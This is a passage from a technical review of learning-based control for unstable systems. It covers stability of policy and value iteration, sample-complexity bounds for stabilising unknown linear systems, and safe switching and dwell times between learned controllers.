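Learning usually takes several rounds, and a controller that learns in operation runs on each intermediate policy in turn. Whether those policies are stabilising depends on the method. Policy iteration evaluates each policy fully before improving it, whereas value iteration makes only one sweep of updates between improvements, so each round takes much less computation. Heydari (2017) explains in *Stability Analysis of Optimal Adaptive Control using Value Iteration with Approximation Errors* that policy iteration keeps every intermediate policy stabilising but has to start from a stabilising one. Value iteration can start from any guess, but stability is then not guaranteed if the controller applies its policies while learning.

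In the single server rack from the first section, the deviation grows by 1 per cent per step without cooling, so any cooling k above 0.01 stabilises it. The optimal policy has k = 0.042. The table compares the cooling after each round of policy iteration and value iteration. Policy iteration starts from an excessive k = 0.5, and value iteration starts from a guess that all future costs are zero.

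| Round | Policy iteration | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.256 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.076 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.051 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 0.011 |

Value iteration begins with no cooling, since cooling costs money and its initial value estimate assigns no penalty to a hot rack. Its first ten policies all fail to stabilise the rack. With a fast computer and a good model, each policy can be replaced after a single step, and the deviation grows by a harmless 5 per cent before the eleventh takes over. If the learner has to keep each policy for 60 steps while it gathers measurements, the same ten policies let the deviation grow 24-fold, which is dangerous.

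Policy iteration also fails if its starting policy is not stabilising. The total cost of the undercooled rack with k = 0.005 is infinite, so repeated evaluation sweeps never converge. Solving the evaluation equation directly gives a cost of −102, which is impossible for a sum of squares. The "improved" policy computed from that cost has k = −0.115. It heats the rack, and the deviation grows by 12.5 per cent per step. The policy improvement theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that the old policy has a finite value. A learner without a stabilising policy has to find one while the system diverges.

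Heydari's own results concern a compromise in which value iteration starts from the value of a stabilising policy. With exact arithmetic, all later policies are then stabilising too. Neural networks and other approximations introduce an error at every update, though, and the errors accumulate. Heydari expresses the permitted error as a fraction c of the immediate cost of being in the present state. Let m be the largest ratio between the starting policy's total cost from a state and that immediate cost. Any single intermediate policy, held fixed, is stabilising if

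c < 1 + 2m − √(4m² + 4m),

which is roughly 1/(4m + 2). If the controller changes policies as it learns, the condition tightens to

c < 1 + 4m − √(16m² + 8m),

or roughly 1/(8m + 2). Changing policies during operation thus halves the error that the proof can tolerate.

Heydari tried this on a simulated Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system that is unstable at rest. There m was about 24, so the limits are 1 per cent for a fixed policy and 0.5 per cent for changing ones. The measured error was 0.21 per cent, below both limits. With the sixth policy held fixed, the oscillator returned to rest from all eight starting points shown. The limit is tighter for the rack, whose heavy-handed policy has a total cost of 339 against an immediate cost of 1. The proof covers changing policies there only if the error stays below 0.04 per cent. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so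 a learner that breaks them may still be stable.

Where the conditions hold, each policy can stay in use for any number of steps, and the only harm from a slow update is worse performance. But this guarantee covers only starting states from which the system never leaves the region where the learner fitted its values. It also assumes that the model of the system is right. If a fault changes the system, the model is no longer right and the current policy is no longer guaranteed to be stabilising.

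### Updating in batches or all the time

Most controllers that learn in operation work in batches. The robots of As and colleagues, for example, keep one policy for a whole episode. The alternative is to adjust the values and the policy together, continuously. Such systems usually consist of two neural networks, a critic that estimates the values and an actor that holds the policy. *Modified value-function-approximation for synchronous policy iteration with single-critic configuration* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) traces the simultaneous version to a 2010 paper by Vamvoudakis and Lewis.

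Simultaneous updating removes the wait for a finished evaluation, so some correction reaches the machine almost at once. It also removes what makes policy iteration safe, because the actor now follows values that are still wrong. Tang and colleagues warn that some of the critic's intermediate settings may yield policies that do not stabilise the system. This is a particular danger in simplified designs, which derive the policy directly from the critic instead of training a separate actor. Other designers have added a correcting term to the learning rule that acts either continuously or only once the program detects instability.

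Tang and colleagues instead add a fixed quadratic term to the value function, which pushes the controller towards balance before the critic has learned anything. In effect, the designer supplies part of a stabilising policy. The proof requires a known model of the system, and it shows that the deviation eventually stays within some bound, though not that it goes to zero.

Continuous updating still requires varied data. Measurements taken while a system stays balanced show little about how it responds elsewhere, so designers often add small deliberate disturbances. In *Asymptotically-Stable Adaptive-Optimal Control Algorithm with Saturating Actuators and Relaxed Persistence of Excitation*, Vamvoudakis, Miranda and Hespanha let the critic learn from stored measurements as well as current ones. The stored set must contain at least as many independent measurements as the critic has adjustable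 weights. In their analysis, the direction with the poorest data limits the speed of learning, much as the rarest pair does in the TNO estimate.

### A disputed stability proof

Vamvoudakis and colleagues went further and claimed that the whole system returns to balance while both networks learn. To ensure this, they added a "robustifying" term to the controller's output. In each control channel, this term equals −K‖x‖²/(A + ‖x‖²), where ‖x‖ is the size of the deviation and K and A are positive constants.

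*A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin, 2021) argues that the proof fails at this term. The proof treats the value function as a measure of distance from balance, which has to fall over time, and assumes the added term always helps it fall. But the term is never positive, so it always pushes the same way, which helps when the system has drifted to one side of balance and does harm when it has drifted to the other.

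Their counterexample is a system with a position and a velocity, in which the actor has already learned the optimal policy perfectly. With A = 1 and K = 3, the added term makes the supposed distance grow when the position is at balance and the velocity is between −2.6 and −0.4. (Osinenko and colleagues print an interval that extends to zero, but their formula gives the narrower one.) A larger K, which should make the controller more robust, widens the interval. A worse consequence of their equations, which they do not mention, is that at a position of −2.6 the added push exactly cancels the restoring force. A system at rest there stays there forever, whereas the optimal policy alone would bring it back.

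The objection therefore looks sound, and Osinenko and colleagues see no simple way to fix the proof. They also dispute the claim about how quickly the critic learns. That part of the proof sets to zero a quantity that is zero only under the optimal policy, so the accuracy of the evaluation depends on the policy in use, and convergence breaks down if the system is unstable. These objections do not show that simultaneous learning fails in practice, but they do mean that a published stability theorem is weak evidence until someone has checked its proof. Osinenko and colleagues list several later papers inspired by the one they criticize.

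### Measured computing times

Learning a policy for a robot takes far longer than applying it. Yun and colleagues trained two policies for each of two simulated machines, a wheeled vehicle that keeps to a lane and a quadrotor that flies a loop under a ceiling. The safe-arrival policy returns the machine to a small region where a simple controller can hold it. The task policy carries out the lane keeping or loop flying, and a safety layer corrects its commands so that this return always remains possible. All training ran on a single V100 graphics processor.

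| | Lane-keeping vehicle | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Training the safe-arrival policy | 842 seconds | 2,409 seconds |
| Operating time simulated in that training | 42 hours | 28 hours |
| Training the task policy | 4.35 hours | 12.75 hours |
| One decision, including the safety layer | 341 microseconds | 623 microseconds |
| Interval between decisions | 50 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds |

The second row follows from the number of training steps, 3 million for the vehicle and 5 million for the quadrotor. Without a simulator, the vehicle would have to drive for 42 hours to gather the same experience. Even 842 seconds is too long for most unstable systems, because a deviation that starts at a tenth of its limit exceeds the limit in that time unless it takes more than about four minutes to double.

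Yun and colleagues point out that the long task training does not delay safe operation, because the safety layer works with any task policy, even an untrained one. This holds as long as the model of the machine is correct. If damage makes the model wrong, the safe-arrival policy may need retraining too, and someone must correct the simulator before that can start.

Recomputing a plan from a model is much faster than learning a policy by trial and error. *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization* (Ladnik, 2026) simulates a controller that first estimates the machine's properties and then plans. Because the machine keeps moving during planning, the controller predicts where the machine will be when the plan is ready and plans from there. A safe baseline policy has to control the machine during the estimation.

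For a quadcopter whose real mass was 0.8 kilograms instead of the assumed 0.65, estimation took 1.4 seconds. Planning took 1.10 of the 1.2 seconds allowed, so the new policy took effect 2.6 seconds after the start. Each later correction to the plan had a limit of 100 milliseconds. These times don't include any delay in noticing the change, because estimation began immediately. The model also had the right form, and only its numbers were wrong.

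For a simulated lunar lander, estimation took 15 seconds and planning took 9.53 of the 10 seconds allowed. The plan covered 1,706 steps, compared with 60 for the quadcopter. The planner uses information about how each step responds to small changes in the state and the controls. Calculating these responses by making trial changes to the model would take about 61,000 extra model calculations per pass for the lander and 2,400 for the quadcopter. Ladnik recommends deriving the responses by formula where possible. The lander's planner found no acceptable improvement in its 9.53 seconds, so it kept the valid policy it started with. The simulated landing still ended softly, with a vertical speed of about 6 centimetres per second just under a metre above the ground.

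## How large the state grows while a stabilising controller is being learned

Policy iteration must start from a stabilising policy, and a fault can leave a controller without one. The controller must then learn how the system responds while the state is already growing. Control theorists have studied how large the state becomes in the hardest version of this problem, where the controller starts with no information about the system and nobody can stop and restart the run.

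The usual model is

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t,

where x_t is a list of n numbers that describe the state at step t, u_t is a list of m inputs and w_t is a disturbance. The matrix A determines how the state develops on its own, and B determines what the inputs do to it. The learner observes x_t and chooses u_t but does not know A or B. It has to find a gain K such that deviations die out under the policy u = Kx.

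Most research on learned control of unstable systems assumes that a stabilising gain is available from the start. In *Learning Stabilizing Controllers for Unstable Linear Quadratic Regulators from a Single Trajectory* (2020), Treven, Curi and colleagues explain that the extra cost, compared with the optimal gain, grows linearly with time if the gain is stabilising but not optimal, and exponentially if it is not stabilising. They add that some growth of the state is inevitable if the learner starts with no knowledge.

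### Why more variables make it worse

With one variable, x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t, the growth is modest. Without noise, the learner can find a by applying no input for one step and dividing the new state by the old one. Applying an input at the next step gives b. If a is 1.1, the state grows by 21 per cent over these two steps, apart from the effect of the input. Noise makes the estimates less accurate, but they need not be exact, because any gain K that puts a + bK between −1 and 1 stabilises the system. Instability also makes estimation easier, because a growing state is easier to distinguish from the noise.

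With n variables, A has n² unknown entries, and each step gives only n equations. Finding all of A therefore takes at least n steps, and by then a deviation that doubles every step has grown by a factor of 2ⁿ.

Measuring more often would reduce how much the state grows between measurements, but the learner would still need time to observe the system, and an unstable system diverges during that time. In *Finite Sample Analyses for Continuous-time Linear Systems*, Zhou, Li and Zhang (2025) point out that without noise, even a very short interval could supply unlimited information. With noise, they prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of 1/√T after observing a system for a time T, however many measurements it takes. The examples in their proof are stable systems, so the exact rate may not apply to a diverging one.

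### A start-up cost that no method avoids

Chen and Hazan (2020) proved in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* that, in the worst case, even a cleverer learner cannot stabilise the system before finding all of A without the state growing large. Their example has d variables, no noise, and an input for each variable. A learner that knew A could choose K = −A and return the state to zero in one step. But the entries of A are random numbers with variance 40/d, so A makes a typical state about 6.3 times as long and turns it in a random direction.

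After t steps, the learner has seen what A does to at most 2t directions, even if we assume it also sees the effect of A on its past inputs. Part of the state lies outside those directions. The learner cannot predict where A will send that part, so it cannot choose an input to cancel it in advance. With high probability, the squared length of the unexplored part at least doubles at each step, and after d/8 steps the squared length of the state is at least 2^(d/8−1). For 800 variables, the state is at least about 8 × 10¹⁴ times its original length after 100 steps, when the learner has explored at most a quarter of the directions. The result also holds for learners that choose their inputs at random.

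Chen and Hazan also give a method whose cost is not much worse than this bound. It pushes with one input, waits several steps while the effect spreads through the system, and then pushes with the next. Each push has to be large enough to outweigh the disturbances and whatever remains of earlier pushes, so the pushes grow exponentially. The constants are too large for practical use. Even in a one-variable system whose deviation at most doubles per step, the first push would be about 10²⁵ times the largest disturbance. Whether a learner could achieve the same guarantee with much smaller inputs was an open question when they wrote.

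### Learning only the unstable directions

A stable part of the system needs no control, so the learner does not have to know how it works. Hu, Wierman and Qu (2022) built a method on this observation in *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*. A matrix A multiplies the state along each of its characteristic directions by a fixed factor, called an eigenvalue. A direction is unstable if its eigenvalue exceeds 1 in size. If only k of the n directions are unstable, the learner has to learn only a k-by-k matrix instead of an n-by-n one. With 128 variables and four unstable directions, that matrix has 16 entries instead of 16,384.

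The method has four stages:

1. The learner applies no input and lets the system diverge. The stable parts shrink while the unstable parts grow, so the state soon lies almost entirely in the unstable directions. The next k states show which directions these are.
2. From the same states, it estimates how the system grows within those directions.
3. It pushes with each input in turn, in proportion to the current size of the state, and measures the effect on the unstable directions a few steps later.
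4. It computes a gain that cancels the growth. The controller then acts only once every few steps, so that whatever its actions stir up in the stable directions can die out in between.

The method takes on the order of k log n steps, and the state grows exponentially in that number instead of in n. In the simplest case, where A is symmetric, the method needs a warm-up and then two steps per unstable direction. Suppose the warm-up takes nine steps. If one direction grows by 10 per cent per step, the other 127 halve each step, and all start equal, the warm-up reduces the stable part of the state to under 1 per cent of the unstable part. The table shows the factor by which a deviation grows in the fastest-growing direction during learning, excluding the effect of the test pushes.

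| Growth per step | 1 unstable direction (11 steps) | 4 unstable directions (17 steps) | 20 unstable directions (49 steps) | Learning all of A (128 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 21 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 5.1 | 107 | 199,000 |
| 50% | 86 | 985 | 4 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10²² |

The first row has the growth rate of the uncooled server racks, 10 per cent per step, at which even the slowest method might be tolerable. A deviation that starts at a tenth of its safe limit reaches the limit after 24 steps, which is enough time to learn seven unstable directions but not eight.

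This is consistent with Chen and Hazan's bound. The eigenvalues of their random matrix spread over a disc of radius 6.3, so about 39 in 40 directions are unstable and almost none can be left out.

The guarantee has demanding conditions. There must be no noise, the inputs must act with reasonable strength on every unstable direction, the largest eigenvalue must be unique, and the stable directions must shrink quickly enough. For example, if the unstable directions grow by factors ranging from 1.1 to 2 at each step, every stable direction must shrink to less than 28 per cent of its size at each step.

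Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2024), in *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*, extended the method to noisy systems and to systems with fewer inputs than unstable directions. Their learner takes the k directions that dominate the whole recorded run, which averages out some of the noise, and it waits before each test push until the state is large compared with the noise. In the example just given, the stable directions need only shrink by half. The state stays below

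exp(O(k log k + log(n − k) + m − log gap)),

where "gap" measures how different the unstable growth factors are. If two directions grow at nearly the same rate, the state keeps almost the same mixture of both, and the learner can hardly tell them apart. In the worst case, this adds a term of order k² to the exponent. In a simulation with 128 variables, four unstable directions and three inputs, the method stabilised the system in fewer steps than Hu and colleagues' version. It also beat two methods that could not begin to stabilise the system until at least 128 steps had passed.

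A learner can also save time by stopping its tests as soon as it has enough data to find a stabilising controller. After every step, the method of Treven and colleagues computes a region that contains the true values of A and B with, say, 95 per cent probability. It then looks for one gain that stabilises every system in the region and stops when it finds one. With random test inputs, the search ends in finite time with high probability. The state still grows exponentially until then, which Treven and colleagues call highly problematic for some applications. They found other test inputs that shortened the search in simulations, but they had no guarantee that the search would end with those inputs.

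### When the input barely reaches the instability

A system with a single unstable direction can be very hard to stabilise. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) considers a chain of n variables with the input at one end and the variable that needs control at the other. Each variable passes on only a fraction μ of what it receives. The learner must find out whether a positive input eventually pushes the last variable up or down, because a gain with the wrong sign cannot stabilise it. But the signal that reaches this variable is tiny, and noise acts on it directly.

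For a limited average input energy σ_u² and a permitted failure probability δ, they prove that the number of samples N must satisfy

Nσ_u² ≥ ½ (1/μ)^(2n−2) ((1 − μ)/μ)² ln(1/(3δ)).

With μ = 0.5, unit input energy and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the bound gives a minimum of 243 samples for five variables, about 249,000 for ten and 2.6 × 10¹¹ for twenty. The bound applies to the product of samples and input energy, so a learner could need fewer samples if it used exponentially stronger inputs, as Chen and Hazan's method does.

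The last variable in the chain has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so it drifts under the noise like a random walk, and the chain does not diverge exponentially. After 249,000 steps, the variable's typical deviation is about 500 times that of a single step. The proof also relies on noise that acts on only one variable. Noise on every variable would disturb the whole chain and could reveal how it works.

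Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, removed both restrictions. Noise acts on every variable of their system, and one eigenvalue, r, is greater than 1. They construct two systems that no single gain can stabilise, even though the systems differ in only one entry of B and the difference shrinks exponentially with n. With r = 1.5, a coupling of 0.1 between neighbouring variables, and n = 5, that entry is 0 in the first system and about 0.02 in the second. The input reaches the unstable direction with about one five-hundred-thousandth of its strength in the first system, and its effect is about 10,000 times greater in the second. A gain strong enough for the first system is therefore far too strong for the second.

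Zeng and colleagues' bound implies that a learner whose input energy equals the noise variance needs at least 9,000 samples to tell the two apart with 95 per cent reliability. Meanwhile, the state grows tenfold every six steps along the unstable direction, so no real machine could complete the run. Zeng and colleagues also tested a standard design method on simulated systems of this family. The number of samples needed for a 90 per cent success rate rose exponentially with the number of variables, even though the method had only one entry to estimate.

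Their system is a hard case for the method of Hu and colleagues, even though it has just one unstable direction, because the input's effect on that direction is exponentially weak. The step count of order k log n omits a constant that becomes very large when the effect is this weak. The results apply to different systems, as the table shows.

| Result | System | Inputs | Noise | What grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
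| Chen and Hazan | Nearly all directions unstable | Unlimited | None needed | State, exponentially in n |
| Hu and colleagues | k unstable directions, each within good reach of the inputs | Unlimited | None | Steps, as k log n |
| Zhang and colleagues | k unstable directions with distinct growth factors | Unlimited | On every variable | State, exponentially in k log k and further terms |
| Tsiamis and colleagues | No exponential divergence, input at the end of a chain | Limited energy | On one variable | Samples, exponentially in chain length |
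| Zeng and colleagues | One unstable direction that the input barely reaches | Limited energy | On every variable | Samples, exponentially in n |

### Many short runs or one long one

If someone can reset the system to its starting point, the state need never grow large. Zhou and colleagues consider a single run infeasible without a stabilising gain, because the state may diverge before the learner finds one. They instead use many runs, each short enough that the system's own dynamics can at most roughly double a deviation. The estimation error falls as 1/√H with the number of runs H, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

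Sadeghi Hafshejani and Shirani Faradonbeh (2026), in *On Stochastic Continuous-Time Linear System Identification for Adaptive Stabilization*, used simulations to test how the number and length of runs affect the chance of learning a stabilising controller. Their main example is a chemical reactor with four state variables and two unstable directions. Its state reaches the order of 10¹⁰ within about ten seconds. In up to 10,000 simulations per setting, they estimated the system matrices A and B from the data, used the estimates to compute a gain, and checked whether it stabilised the true system. The probability of failure fell exponentially with the total observation time, and a few long runs did about as well as many short ones.

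Ten one-second runs and one ten-second run provide equivalent information, but the state grows far more in the single long run. A deviation along the reactor's faster unstable direction grows exponentially at a rate of 1.99 per second, so it increases about sevenfold in each one-second run and more than 400-million-fold in the ten-second run.

Stronger test inputs helped less than earlier theory had suggested, because the logarithm of the failure probability improved only with the logarithm of the input's variance. For a system made of two such reactors, the fitted formula implies that a tenfold cut in the failure probability takes another 8.4 seconds of observation at an input variance of 2, and 2.4 seconds at a variance of 50. Over that extra time in a single run, the deviation would grow about 20-million-fold at the lower variance and 110-fold at the higher one. Strong inputs may therefore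 be worth the disturbance they cause if nobody can reset the system.

The experiments also support learning only the unstable directions. When the researchers made one stable direction hard to observe, the estimates of A and B became much worse, but the resulting gains stabilised the system about as often as before.

### The cost of trying candidate controllers

Engineers can sometimes prepare a list of possible models, each with a controller that stabilises it. The learner then only has to find the right entry, but it searches by trying controllers that may make the system less stable. *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (Sun and Jadbabaie, 2026) analyses this search for N candidates when the learner observes only some of the state variables.

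The method applies one candidate at a time for a fixed period. It estimates the state at the start of the period from the first few measurements, so that growth caused by an earlier candidate does not count against the current one. It then runs two tests. The first checks whether the measurements end up far from the candidate model's prediction, and catches a destabilising controller at least 40 per cent of the time. The second checks whether the system responds to small random inputs as the model predicts, and catches a controller that is stabilising but wrong at least half the time. The method next applies the candidate with the highest total of average score and a bonus for having had few trials.

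With high probability, this method finds the matching controller among N candidates in O(N log² N) steps, compared with O(N²) for the same researchers' earlier method. The bound on the state during the search contains a factor of exp(O(N log N)), because each of about N log N periods could multiply the deviation. This factor depends on the number of candidates rather than the number of variables, so a short list of candidates can help greatly in a large system.

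Sun and Jadbabaie simulated an unstable system whose input strength could lie anywhere between 1 and 40, with 21 candidates and periods of up to 0.2 seconds. Without control, a deviation in this system grows exponentially at a rate of 2 per second, or by about 49 per cent per 0.2-second period. If the wrong controllers neither slowed nor sped up this growth, 20 failed trials would multiply a deviation by about 3,000. Sixty-four trials, which is N log N for 21 candidates, would multiply it by about 10¹¹.

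They regard such a series of failures as very unlikely, since the matching controller soon scores best. In the simulation, their method produced a smaller peak than a classical supervisor that waited at least 0.2 seconds between switches. They attribute this mainly to an extra rule that ended a trial as soon as the first test failed. However, their method returned to testing other candidates several times, whereas the classical supervisor stopped switching once it found a suitable one. On a real machine, each return to a destabilising controller would be a new risk.

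### From bounds on size to safe sets

These theorems bound the size of the state, the number of samples or the regret (the excess cost over the best policy). None gives the probability that the state leaves a specified safe set. Most of the bounds contain unspecified constants, so an engineer cannot compare them with a limit of 12 degrees or 10 centimetres.

The methods that recover from exponential growth also assume that the inputs are unlimited and that the system stays linear however large the state becomes. In a real machine, the state would leave the recoverable set long before it had grown 10¹⁴-fold. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that the safe limit is 10 times the starting deviation and the recoverable limit is 20 times. At 10 per cent growth per step, the deviation passes the recoverable limit after about 31 steps. By the step count used above, a learner facing eight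 to eleven unstable directions would finish after the state had left the safe set but while it could still return. With twelve unstable directions, the learner would finish after the state had passed the recoverable limit.

Few real systems are completely unknown. *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) starts learning from an existing policy, because many devices already run on one that engineers found by experience or other design methods. A fault may make that policy unsuitable, but much of the old model of the system usually remains correct. In Ladnik's quadcopter simulation, for instance, only the numbers in the model were wrong. How much an old model helps depends on where it is wrong. In the five-variable example from Zeng and colleagues, an error of 0.02 in one entry is enough to make a stabilising gain destabilise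 the system.

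## When a policy can safely stay in force, and when frequent updates do harm

The exit time is a deadline for updating only if the current policy would let the state leave the safe set. If the policy keeps the state in an invariant set within the safe set, the only harm from a late update is lost reward. Updates also carry risk, because each one changes the rule governing the state's motion and relies on limited data, so updating as fast as possible can be the wrong aim.

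### Choosing only among safe policies

If every policy the learner may choose keeps the same set invariant, the system cannot leave that set even if the learner chooses badly, late or at random. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated quadcopter that flies to a point and hovers there. The learning program picks feedback gains from a finite table rather than commanding thrust and torque directly, and each gain stabilises the craft on its own.

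The reward penalizes position error, tilt, control effort and every change of gains. After training, Tsai and colleagues simulated 40 ten-second flights for each of four ways of choosing the gains, ranging from the learned choice to a purely random one. No flight exceeded a limit on position, speed or attitude.

| Share of random choices | Average reward | Changes of gains per flight | Largest pitch angle |
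|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1,873 | 27 | 18.0° |
| 10% | −1,914 | 206 | 18.0° |
| 30% | −2,143 | 515 | 18.3° |
| All | −2,353 | 987 | 18.8° |

Choosing at random raised the total penalty by about a quarter, partly because changing gains incurs a deduction, but barely affected the largest pitch angle. A learner that took an hour to find the best choice would lose reward during that hour but keep the craft in the air.

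For this to work, designers need in advance a model of the craft, a table of gains checked against that model, and a limit on how sharply the planned path may bend. In the simulation, the craft's mass and inertia never changed. A broken propeller would invalidate the whole table at once, and the learner would then have no safe policy to choose.

The proof also doesn't guarantee safety when the controller switches between sets of gains. Each set of gains has its own measure of distance from hover, and therefore its own invariant set, so a state inside one invariant set may lie outside the next. To limit switching, Tsai and colleagues made the simulated controller hold each choice for a fixed number of steps. A flight has 1,000 steps, so a hold of even two steps would allow at most 500 changes. Random choice produced 987, so either changes were counted separately on each of the three axes or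 the hold lasted only one step. The evidence that switching is safe is therefore experimental, and 40 flights without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7 per cent.

*SafeAdapt* restricts the policy's parameters instead of its actions. An engineer first labels every action that could lead straight into an unsafe state. The program then looks for the largest box around the current neural network's parameters in which every network gives the safe actions enough of the total probability to ensure that the most probable action is safe. If a state has three safe actions, for example, they need a combined share of three quarters, because at least one of them then has a probability above one quarter and all the unsafe actions together have less. Whenever a learning step moves a parameter out of the box, the program moves it back to the edge.

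The researchers tested this on Frozen Lake, a grid that an agent must cross without falling into holes. They trained policies on one layout, retrained them on a second and tried them on the first again. After unrestricted retraining, 10 per cent of the policies still avoided the holes in the first layout, and none reached the goal. With a standard method that penalises changes to important parameters, 60 per cent avoided the holes and 30 per cent reached the goal. With *SafeAdapt*, all avoided the holes and 90 per cent reached the goal. All three methods solved the second layout.

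*SafeAdapt*'s guarantee covers only the first layout of the lake, so if the holes have moved, it does not cover the current one. The method protects a learner against forgetting what it knew, but not against a change that makes the old behaviour unsafe. Forgetting is still a real danger. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) uses soft limits, which permit some violations, and notes that hard limits would make it essential never to forget safety-critical behaviour.

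### How two stabilising policies can destabilise a system

Suppose two machines stand side by side and heat each other. Let x and y be their deviations from the desired temperatures, and let u and v be the heating or cooling that the controller applies. From one step to the next,

x → 1.1x + 2y + u and y → 2x + 1.1y + v.

The system is unstable without control. Policy A cancels the first machine's effect on the second and damps both, which leaves x → 0.5x + 2y and y → 0.5y. Policy B cancels the second machine's effect on the first and damps both, which leaves x → 0.5x and y → 2x + 0.5y. Each policy stabilises the system. If x starts at 0 and y at 1, both deviations are below 0.04 after ten steps of policy A, and smaller still after ten steps of policy B.

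If the controller alternates between A and B at every step, y reaches 1,721 after ten steps. Under policy A, a deviation in y increases x before both decay. The controller then switches to policy B while x is large, which produces an even larger y. Either policy would have removed the temporary growth if it had stayed in force.

Dwell time is the minimum time a controller must stay in force before the next switch. The table shows how the deviation changes over one full cycle, in which each policy runs for the same number of steps.

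| Steps under each policy | Deviation after one cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | × 4.49 |
| 2 | × 4.12 |
| 3 | × 2.28 |
| 4 | × 1.01 |
| 5 | × 0.39 |

A dwell time of five steps is enough here, even if the later stretches vary in length. More generally, switching among a finite number of stable linear closed-loop systems is stable if the dwell time is long enough, a result by Geromel and Colaneri that the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) reproduces. *The length of switching intervals of a stable linear system* (2022) adds that long intervals never threaten stability, so an engineer has to check only the short ones. Both results require every policy to be stabilising.

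Switching policies in quick succession is not always dangerous. It is dangerous in the example because each switch raises the expected total cost from the current state. Policy iteration with exact values and a correct model avoids this, because each new policy has an expected total cost no higher than the last one's from any state.

Calculated dwell times can also be far longer than necessary. *Fast Feedback Control over Multi-hop Wireless Networks with Mode Changes* (2019) describes an experiment in which a remote controller balanced an inverted pendulum while switching between updates every 30 milliseconds and updates every 40. The pendulum stayed up even when the controller switched much more often than the paper's theorem allowed, and the dwell time made hardly any visible difference to performance.

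Hespanha et al. (2003) warn that a fixed dwell time can also do harm, because the active controller's performance may become unacceptable before the rule permits a switch. A nonlinear system may even diverge to infinity in a finite time. For instance, a deviation x that grows at the rate x² goes from 2 to infinity in half a second. They therefore studied rules that switch controllers based on a monitoring signal instead of after a fixed time.

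### Conditions for a safe switch

A dwell time is hard to calculate for a system that is still being learned. In *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026) consider a linear system that must pass through a series of operating modes whose dynamics the controller does not know. After each switch, the controller finds out which mode comes next and decides how long to wait before switching again. Their motivating example is a doctor who can leave a patient unstable by changing treatment too early.

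Their condition is that the expected squared size of the state at the next switch must be at most a fraction α of its size at the previous one, plus an allowance for noise. It is sufficient to wait for

τ = [ln ρ + ln χ + ln(1/α)] / ln(1/(1 − η))

steps, or one step if that is longer. Here ρ shows how unevenly the current policy's total cost depends on the direction of the deviation, as the ratio of the highest cost to the lowest. χ is the same ratio for the next policy, and η is the share of the remaining cost that the current policy is sure to remove at each step. All three come from policy evaluation, so a controller has to evaluate both policies before it knows how long to hold the first.

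For the two machines above, with α = 0.5 and almost free cooling, the formula gives 75 steps, although five are enough to meet the condition. The extra steps do no harm as long as both policies are stabilising. If a deviation grows by 10 per cent per step under one of them, it will be about 1,270 times as large after 75 steps.

Chekan and colleagues guard against this in two ways. Their program uses a known stabilising policy for each mode until it has enough data on that mode to guarantee stability with a learned one. It also keeps the policy fixed between switches and adds the new data to its estimates only afterwards. The program must start with those known policies and an estimate of the dynamics that is already close to the truth. Its extra control cost, compared with a controller that knows every mode, grows with the number of switches to the power of ¾, plus a term for switches that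 raise the cost of later ones. "Safe" here means only that the expected size of the state stays bounded, so the state may still cross a particular temperature limit.

Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, do without a minimum dwell time. They let a new neural controller take over only if the state is small enough for it at that moment:

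γ_F (γ_M + 1) |x| ≤ r.

Here |x| is the size of the state, γ_F is an upper bound on how strongly the machine amplifies commands and disturbances, γ_M is the corresponding bound for the new controller, and r is the allowance for this update. If γ_F is 2 and r is 1, a forceful controller with γ_M = 4 may take over only when |x| is at most 0.1, while a gentle one with γ_M = 1 may take over when |x| is at most 0.25. If the condition fails, the old controller stays in force. The simulations use a version in which the allowances must also shrink over time, fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

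Stability does not depend on how good the new controller is, so the program can stop calculating early and use the unfinished result. In one simulation, two robots passed through a narrow gap while the program attempted an update every 0.1 seconds. Over 50 runs, the average cost was 35 per cent lower than with a controller trained in advance, and 40 per cent lower when sudden shocks hit the robots.

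These frequent updates were safe because a simple feedback controller had already stabilised the robots. The theorem requires either such a controller or a machine that is stable by itself. It also requires a correct model, and Saccani and colleagues leave robustness against model errors to later work. If a fault made the basic controller destabilising, the state would soon grow too large for their rule to allow any update, and the old controller would stay in force just when the system most needed a new one.

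### Pausing policy learning

Even if switching causes no instability, constant updating can reduce the reward. *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2024) analyses a learner that works in fixed intervals. At the start of each interval, the learner forecasts the action values at its end. It then updates its policy towards that forecast for part of the interval and holds the policy fixed for the rest.

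Their upper bound on the regret has three parts, which account for unfinished optimisation, forecasting errors and changes in the environment. In a stationary environment, the bound is lowest with no pause. When the environment changes, a pause of some length minimises the third part but also reduces optimisation, so the best pause length balances these two effects.

A learner can adapt too early as well as too late. Lee and colleagues give the example of a shop's recommendation program that predicts a customer will start to prefer a different product, but not when. If the program changes its recommendations immediately, the shop loses sales until the customer's taste changes. Pausing updates limits how far the policy adapts to a predicted change before it happens.

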